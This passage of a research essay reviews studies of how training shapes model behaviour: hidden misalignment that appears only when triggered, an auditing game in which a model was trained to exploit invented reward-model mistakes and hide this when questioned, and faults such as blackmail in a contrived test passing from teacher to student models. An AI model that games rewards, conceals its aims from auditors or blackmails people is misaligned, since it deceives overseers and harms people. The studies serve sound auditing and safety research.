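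The model in this experiment learned by imitating examples, so the experiment doesn't show directly what rewards would do. But it does show that we can't tell what an example taught a model by reading that example alone. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) argue in *Conditional misalignment* that common remedies can leave misbehaviour hidden until something in the context triggers it. A developer who tests a model only with ordinary prompts could therefore conclude that an inoculation prompt had worked when the model still misbehaves in other contexts.

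Apollo's list of open problems predicts that inoculation prompts would slow the growth of reward-seeking but not stop it, and that they could even make the problem worse if the model had not noticed any conflict between what developers wanted and what they rewarded. Developers could test this with contrastive documents. They could train two copies of a model on the same faulty tests, one with permission to cheat and one without, and then compare how far each copy serves the grader rather than the task.

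### Four teams and a hidden objective

A model's developers can look at its training data, but an outsider who can only question the model has to guess at its past. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) studied how much access to the training data helps by building a model with an aim they knew and asking others to find it (*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*).

Researchers invented 52 mistakes that reward models supposedly make, such as scoring recipes higher if they contain chocolate, and trained a model on documents describing all of them. They then trained it to exploit 47 of the mistakes, with no examples of the other five. The model began exploiting those five more often as well. It also exploited some new mistakes that it read about in news articles in its prompt. The researchers also trained it to conceal this behaviour when questioned.

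One of the five was ending a poem with a stanza about the poem itself, which reward models supposedly like. Training never rewarded the model for writing such a stanza, but the habit belongs to a broader disposition to do whatever reward models are said to like, and the rewards for the other 47 behaviours had strengthened that disposition. A similar argument about "Warsaw" had to assume that feedback on other questions shaped the answer. Here the researchers could test the assumption because they had held five behaviours back. When they left out the documents about reward models, the model exploited the mistakes much less.

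Four teams who knew nothing about this then investigated the model. Three received training data, in which about one text in 10,000 described the invented mistakes.

| Team | What it used | Found the objective? | Researcher-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | training data and the model's internal activity | yes | 1.5 |
| 2 | training data, the model's internal activity and prompts | yes | 31 |
| 3 | training data and prompts | yes | 10 |
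| 4 | prompts only | no | over 70 |

The first team's lone researcher used a *sparse autoencoder*, which breaks a network's internal activity into parts that people can often interpret. A sentence about an AI with worrying behaviour activated one of these parts, and the training texts that also activated it were the documents about reward models.

Teams 3 and 4 are the most useful to compare, because neither looked inside the model. Team 3 wrote the first words of the model's private notes and let it continue. The model mentioned reward models and an Oxford study, which gave the team terms to search for in the data, though a search for a fictional person's name led them to the documents first. Team 4 noticed many of the same kinds of oddities but couldn't rule out that developers had trained the model to produce each one directly. With the data, they could have ruled this out for many of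 the oddities, because it contained no examples of them.

This is good evidence that training data can help explain behaviour that no reward directly produced. But the teams differed in size and experience, and some documents in the game conveniently stated the crucial facts outright. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, have since released a similar model for others to try their methods on.

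### Traits from the model that wrote the answers

In ordinary training, there may be no document that states the cause of a trait. Developers often train a model on example answers from another model, the *teacher*, which can pass on some of its faults. *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect* reports that deleting the examples that show a fault and training again often has little effect. In one collection, fewer than 0.2% of the texts contained both "valid" and a word such as "feeling". Researchers removed the 10% of texts that seemed most responsible, but the model trained on the rest still told people that their feelings were valid.

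An experiment in Google DeepMind's *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?* explains part of this. The team studied two faults of Gemini 3 Flash, doubting that the year is 2026 and resorting to blackmail in a contrived test. They started with the model before it had been trained on any example answers, then trained it several times on the same 10,000 prompts, changing only the source of the answers. Both faults appeared when the answers came from Gemini 3.1 Pro, but neither appeared with the answers Olmo's developers had used, which came from two other models.

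To trace the doubts about the year, the team then picked out the 734 prompts where an answer from either Gemini or Olmo mentioned a date. For blackmail, they picked out 540 where an answer involved role-play. Replacing Gemini's answers to these prompts with Olmo's removed the corresponding fault, but deleting the prompts had almost no effect.

If the prompts about dates are deleted, the student can still learn the fault from the rest of Gemini's answers. Geneticists face a similar problem when one gene makes up for the loss of another. The team doesn't know whether the remaining answers contain milder versions of the fault or suggest a general character that goes with it. Replacing Gemini's answers about dates, rather than deleting the prompts, also gives the student examples of different behaviour.

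Because the team repeated the training with one thing changed, their experiment is better evidence of what caused the trait than any test of a finished model. But it doesn't show that the trait serves a task. The student gained nothing from doubting the year except a closer match to a teacher that also doubted it. So we can know in detail where a behaviour came from and still have no reason to say it serves any purpose beyond matching the teacher.

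The method did not explain every fault. Gemini also expresses distress when people repeatedly tell it that it is wrong, and this depended more on the choice of prompts than on the teacher. Conmy's *Open distillation of hereditary traits* found that the same fault can pass from teacher to student in open models. Anthropic has shown that a teacher can pass on a trait even through seemingly unrelated data, but the transfer failed when the teacher and student began as different pretrained models. Google DeepMind's teachers and student did begin as different models, so a different mechanism was probably responsible there.

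The teacher's faults may have come from rewards. In *Motivated reasoning can transfer through supervised distillation*, Koghuashvili (2026) started with a model that had learned to favour gambles and sometimes made excuses for breaking rules against gambling. Other models trained on its answers began to make such excuses, even when the answers came only from dilemmas where gambling broke no rule. Nobody had rewarded these students for gambling, so their own training record would contain only imitation. We would have to look at the teacher's record to find the reward that explains the habit.

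This may bear on the failure to find reward-seeking in Olmo 3, which was trained on example answers from QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1. Both of those models had been through reinforcement learning. If Olmo 3 inherited some concern for graders from them, it would have had that concern before its own reinforcement learning, so comparing the model before and after that stage could miss it. Researchers could check by training one copy of Olmo on those answers and another on human-written answers, then giving both copies the contrastive documents.
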